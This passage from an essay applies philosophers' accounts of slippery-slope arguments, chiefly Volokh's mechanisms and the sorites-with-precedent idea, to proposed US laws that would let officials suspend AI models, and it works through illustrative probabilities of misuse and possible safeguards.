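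Walton's model, which involves a loss of control, fits a drug user better than a government. Legislators do not become addicted to suspending AI models, so it seems they could refuse the bad step when someone proposes it. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, call this the "automaton objection", because anyone making a slippery-slope argument seems to treat future decision-makers as machines. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, answers that different people will be deciding. A senator who votes for a shutdown power in 2027 may have lost her seat by 2031, and even if she keeps it she will have only one vote. For Volokh, a slippery slope exists whenever a decision you like materially increases the chance that others will make one you oppose, even if nobody loses control. Walton considers this definition too minimal, but it suits legislation better than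 his own.

Rizzo and Whitman also discuss the objection that people in the future may know better. Legislators in 2035 might have good reasons to suspend models that help with fraud, even though their predecessors left fraud out of the law. The critic therefore has to show that the later step would be wrong, not just that it would go further.

### How one order could lead to the next

Volokh's main contribution is a list of ways one decision can make another more likely. Some of them are a serious worry for a shutdown power, and others are much less worrying.

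One way a first step can lead to a second is by making it cheaper. Volokh imagines a town deciding whether to install street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras if the police soon erase the tapes, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. But 30% of each of the last two groups think the cameras would cost too much. At first, 42% would vote for the full system and 56% for cameras with prompt erasure. Once the cameras are up, the objection to their cost disappears, and 60% vote to add face recognition and archives. The voters who wanted the tapes erased have helped bring about the system they opposed.

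An off-switch built for one purpose can make the next order easier to carry out. The first order under a new law might take months while developers build controls and officials write procedures, and then the second might take only a phone call. But the switch itself probably matters less than this suggests, because Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours even though no law had required it to build one.

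The bigger change may be that officials could target their orders more precisely. The Fable 5 order hurt the government partly because it cut off every customer and everyone noticed. The Kill Switch Act's power to suspend a single account would avoid that, but it would also let officials cut off one critic with little publicity. Legislators have to weigh the reduced harm from justified orders against the risk that abusive ones will be easier to hide.

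A law can also create pressure for more laws to enforce it. Volokh's example is a voter who would rather keep marijuana legal but, once it is banned, dislikes seeing people flout the ban and supports harsher policing. People could similarly flout an order to shut down an AI model if they had already downloaded its weights and could run their own copies. Some legislators who had been lukewarm about the shutdown power might then vote for inspections of data centres, just because they disliked seeing an official order ignored.

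Laws may change attitudes too. People who have no time to study a subject often take the law as evidence of what is right. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complex subjects, where few people have firm views and most trust the institution that made the law, though he says this is unproven. AI is complex, but many Americans distrust Congress, which should weaken the effect.

The lesson people draw from a power also matters. Volokh points out that cameras at traffic lights might teach voters that the government may photograph people who run red lights, or that it may record everyone in public. A shutdown law could also teach them that the government may stop a model that is about to kill people, or that it decides which models are fit for the public. Lawyers draw lessons too, and the reporting duty Biden imposed, a modest safety measure, later made it harder for Anthropic to argue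 that the Defense Production Act does not cover AI.

Small changes attract little attention. Volokh notes that reporters would rather write about something new than about the sixth or seventh step in a sequence, and that voters who don't care much about a change tend to defer to those who do. The Kill Switch Act would have the secretary of homeland security revise its coverage every year. The first revision might make the news, but a fifth that added one more type of system probably wouldn't. But the affected companies, which can afford lobbyists, would notice.

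A new law can also shift political power by shrinking the group that would oppose the next one. If a licensing scheme drove small developers out of business, fewer companies would be left to fight a stricter scheme. The Kill Switch Act would be unlikely to do this because it covers only systems that earn their developer at least $500 million a year.

Finally, a victory can give a movement momentum, because legislators want to join the side that seems to be winning. Volokh suggests compromises in which each side gets something, so that neither looks like the clear winner. The draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, which pairs a federal testing body with a temporary ban on some state AI laws, might work this way. Momentum can also build against a power. If a secretary were caught using a shutdown power for revenge, Congress might find it easier to repeal the power than to extend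 it.

### From a hospital to a critic

Vague terms also create slippery slopes. The ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites, starts from the premise that taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap. If that is always true, a single grain must also be a heap. Rizzo and Whitman describe a slippery-slope process they call "sorites with precedent", in which each decision about a vague term becomes the standard for the next. Officials can therefore move far from the term's original meaning through a series of small steps.

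Suppose a law lets a secretary suspend any model that causes "serious harm". She suspends one that helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers. The next model helped them shut down a bank's computers. A third helped them empty customers' accounts, and a fourth spread a false rumour that made customers withdraw their savings. A fifth published an accurate criticism of the bank that also made customers withdraw their savings. Each case resembles the one before it, but the last has almost nothing in common with the first.

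Rizzo and Whitman explain why this kind of reasoning fails. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because both are long and thin, but it doesn't follow that an orange is like a cigar. To say two cases are alike, you need a theory of which features matter. If the law states that the hospital attack counts because it is likely to kill people, the secretary can't use it as a precedent for the bank attack, so the chain breaks at the second step.

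A numerical threshold can also help keep a power from expanding. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is somewhat arbitrary, since 49 would be nearly as bad, but officials cannot easily stretch it. Walton recommends looking for a "bright line" of this kind. Volokh warns that such a line holds only if later legislators and judges keep it where it is. A bright line in a statute therefore protects people better against a secretary, who has to obey it, than against Congress, which can change it.

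### Putting numbers on the slope

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

A long chain of events is less likely than it sounds when told as a story. Suppose a critic predicts that after Congress grants a shutdown power, one secretary will use it in a real emergency, a successor will use it in a doubtful case, Congress will then widen the definition of harm, and a third secretary will suspend a chatbot for its political answers. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

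But the mechanisms that Volokh describes would make later steps more likely once the earlier ones had happened. If the chances of the four steps were 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of all four would be about 25%. The 6% also covers only one route to this abuse, so it isn't the overall chance that somebody will misuse the power. For example, a secretary might suspend the chatbot in the law's first year, without waiting for anyone to widen the law.

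It is simpler to estimate the overall risk from the chance of misuse in any one year. Even a 3% yearly chance means a 45.6% chance of at least one misuse over 20 years (1 − 0.97²⁰). This assumes that the risk is the same every year, whoever is in office.

That figure still overstates the effect of the new power, because officials could misuse the powers they already have. Suppose the yearly chance that they misuse some power against an AI company is 2% without the new law and 3% with it. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one misuse would be 33.2% without the law and 45.6% with it, so the new power would add 12.4 percentage points.

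Supporters then have to show that the power prevents enough harm to justify the risk of misuse. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a typical misuse, the power would be worth having if it lowered the 20-year chance of a catastrophe by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. It might do that if officials could stop a model during an attack, but not if the attackers were running their own copy. The power would have to prevent far more harm if the misuse could also be catastrophic. For example, a president who used a shutdown power to win an election and then dismantle democracy might do as much damage as the attack the power was meant to stop.

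People on both sides can therefore agree that a slope exists and still disagree about the law. Someone who mainly fears losing access to a chatbot for a few weeks should accept a good deal of risk to avoid mass deaths, while someone who mainly fears authoritarian government should accept much less.

### Would refusing the power keep officials off the slope?

The best argument for a new statute comes from comparing it with existing powers. If Congress refuses to grant a narrow shutdown power, officials who face a dangerous model may use a broader law written for something else, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to Fable 5. On this view, refusing the new power does not prevent mission creep, because officials are already repurposing existing laws with fewer safeguards.

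Three days after the order, Rozenshtein similarly argued that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. He also cited Dario Amodei, who had called days before the order for a power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

Amodei's view carries some weight because he supports a power that officials could use against his own company. But a large developer can afford outside assessments more easily than a small rival can, and Anthropic would benefit from replacing unpredictable orders with a fixed procedure. These interests are a reason to judge the proposal by the text of an actual bill, though they do not make it wrong.

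Opponents can reply that a new statute would add a power without removing the existing ones. The president would still have export controls, the Defense Production Act and procurement law, and could choose whichever had the weakest safeguards. The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, and one of the designations survived. Even the FRONTIER Act, which tries to make its own procedure exclusive, would not rule this out.

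The same shutdown clause could make misuse more or less likely, depending on what the rest of the statute does to older laws. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of misuse under the older laws is 2%. If the new law simply adds to them, that chance might rise to 3%, as in the earlier example. If it replaces their most dangerous uses, the yearly chance might fall to 1.5%, which would lower the 20-year chance from about 33% to about 26%.

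A shutdown statute might make the old laws harder to stretch even if it left them unchanged, because judges would ask why officials had not used the procedure Congress wrote for the purpose. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, several justices gave weight to the other ways Congress had provided to deal with strikes. They also noted that Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize industries. This reasoning also helps opponents of a shutdown power, since a clear vote to reject one might count against a president who later ordered a shutdown anyway. A bill that merely died in committee would be much weaker evidence of what Congress wanted.

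### Spreading the power or refusing to build it

In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Leicht thinks that government control of frontier AI will grow whatever Congress does. He describes how a voluntary review could become a real restraint. Once the National Security Agency sees models before anyone else and has weeks to consider them, officials will realise that they can intervene. They may be able to delay a release without banning anything, by running the tests slowly or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday.

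Leicht's slippery-slope argument is better than most because he identifies what drives the process, early access to information, and explains what happens next. He goes too far in calling the process inevitable. He acknowledges that officials often have to retreat from their first demands, though he thinks some of the control usually remains.

Leicht proposes spreading authority among several institutions. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved so that the intelligence agencies don't take over, and private evaluators to become so good at testing models that the government has less reason to do it all in secret. He also urges Congress to pass a minimal law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act, warning that laws written during a crisis, such as the Patriot Act, tend to give the executive more power. Dividing authority would make it harder for one official to act out of spite, but it could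 slow the response to a real attack. Private evaluators may hesitate to criticise the developers who pay them. Leicht accepts that none of this would stop a government determined to abuse its power.

*Misalignment by design*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that the federal government should mostly not regulate AI, and that the urgent task is to prevent the machinery for governing it from being built at all. The institute mainly fears that officials will use AI to monitor and manage people. It expects "immense" political pressure to do so once the government has that capacity.

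That is Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism. It is a strong argument against a permanent system for watching what people do with AI, but a weaker one against a power to suspend one model for a few weeks, which gives officials much less information. The institute would rather have the law punish fraud, negligence and other wrongful conduct, whether or not someone used AI. But a court can punish a negligent developer only after the damage, and no company could pay for a million deaths. Refusing new powers would also leave the existing ones in place, so anyone who takes this position should want Congress to narrow the current laws.

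### Testing the argument

Some philosophers would rather avoid slippery-slope arguments altogether. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, thinks that even when one is cogent, another argument can usually make the same point better. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* makes a slippery-slope argument against using them. Such arguments rely on people being bad at sticking to distinctions, but then people will also be bad at distinguishing good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, so perhaps they should not start using them.

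Ignoring what later officials might do with a power would be reckless, but frightening stories about the future are easy to invent, so it helps to ask the same questions of each one. One example is the claim that a shutdown power will lead to a president silencing chatbots before an election.

1. **What is the mechanism?** "Governments always want more" is not enough. The critic might argue that controls over individual accounts would make a political order cheap and hard to notice, or that "serious harm" would stretch from one case to the next.
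2. **What is the evidence for each step?** Officials restricted Fable 5 within a day of a warning, and Missouri's attorney general demanded records from companies because of how their chatbots ranked presidents. No American official is known to have ordered a model offline because of its political answers, so the last step is still a prediction.
3. **What would happen without the power?** The critic should subtract the misuse that would occur under older laws, then compare the rest with the catastrophes the power might prevent. Supporters should apply the same scepticism to their own predictions, because a story about an AI catastrophe is also a chain of uncertain steps.
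4. **Would a safeguard break the chain?** A ban on orders based on opinions would make the political order illegal, and a hearing within days would limit what a president could gain by issuing it anyway. If Congress had to approve any wider definition of harm, officials could not extend the law through small yearly revisions. When a critic can show that the likeliest path to abuse would get past all of these, legislators have a good reason to vote against the power or to demand a different one.
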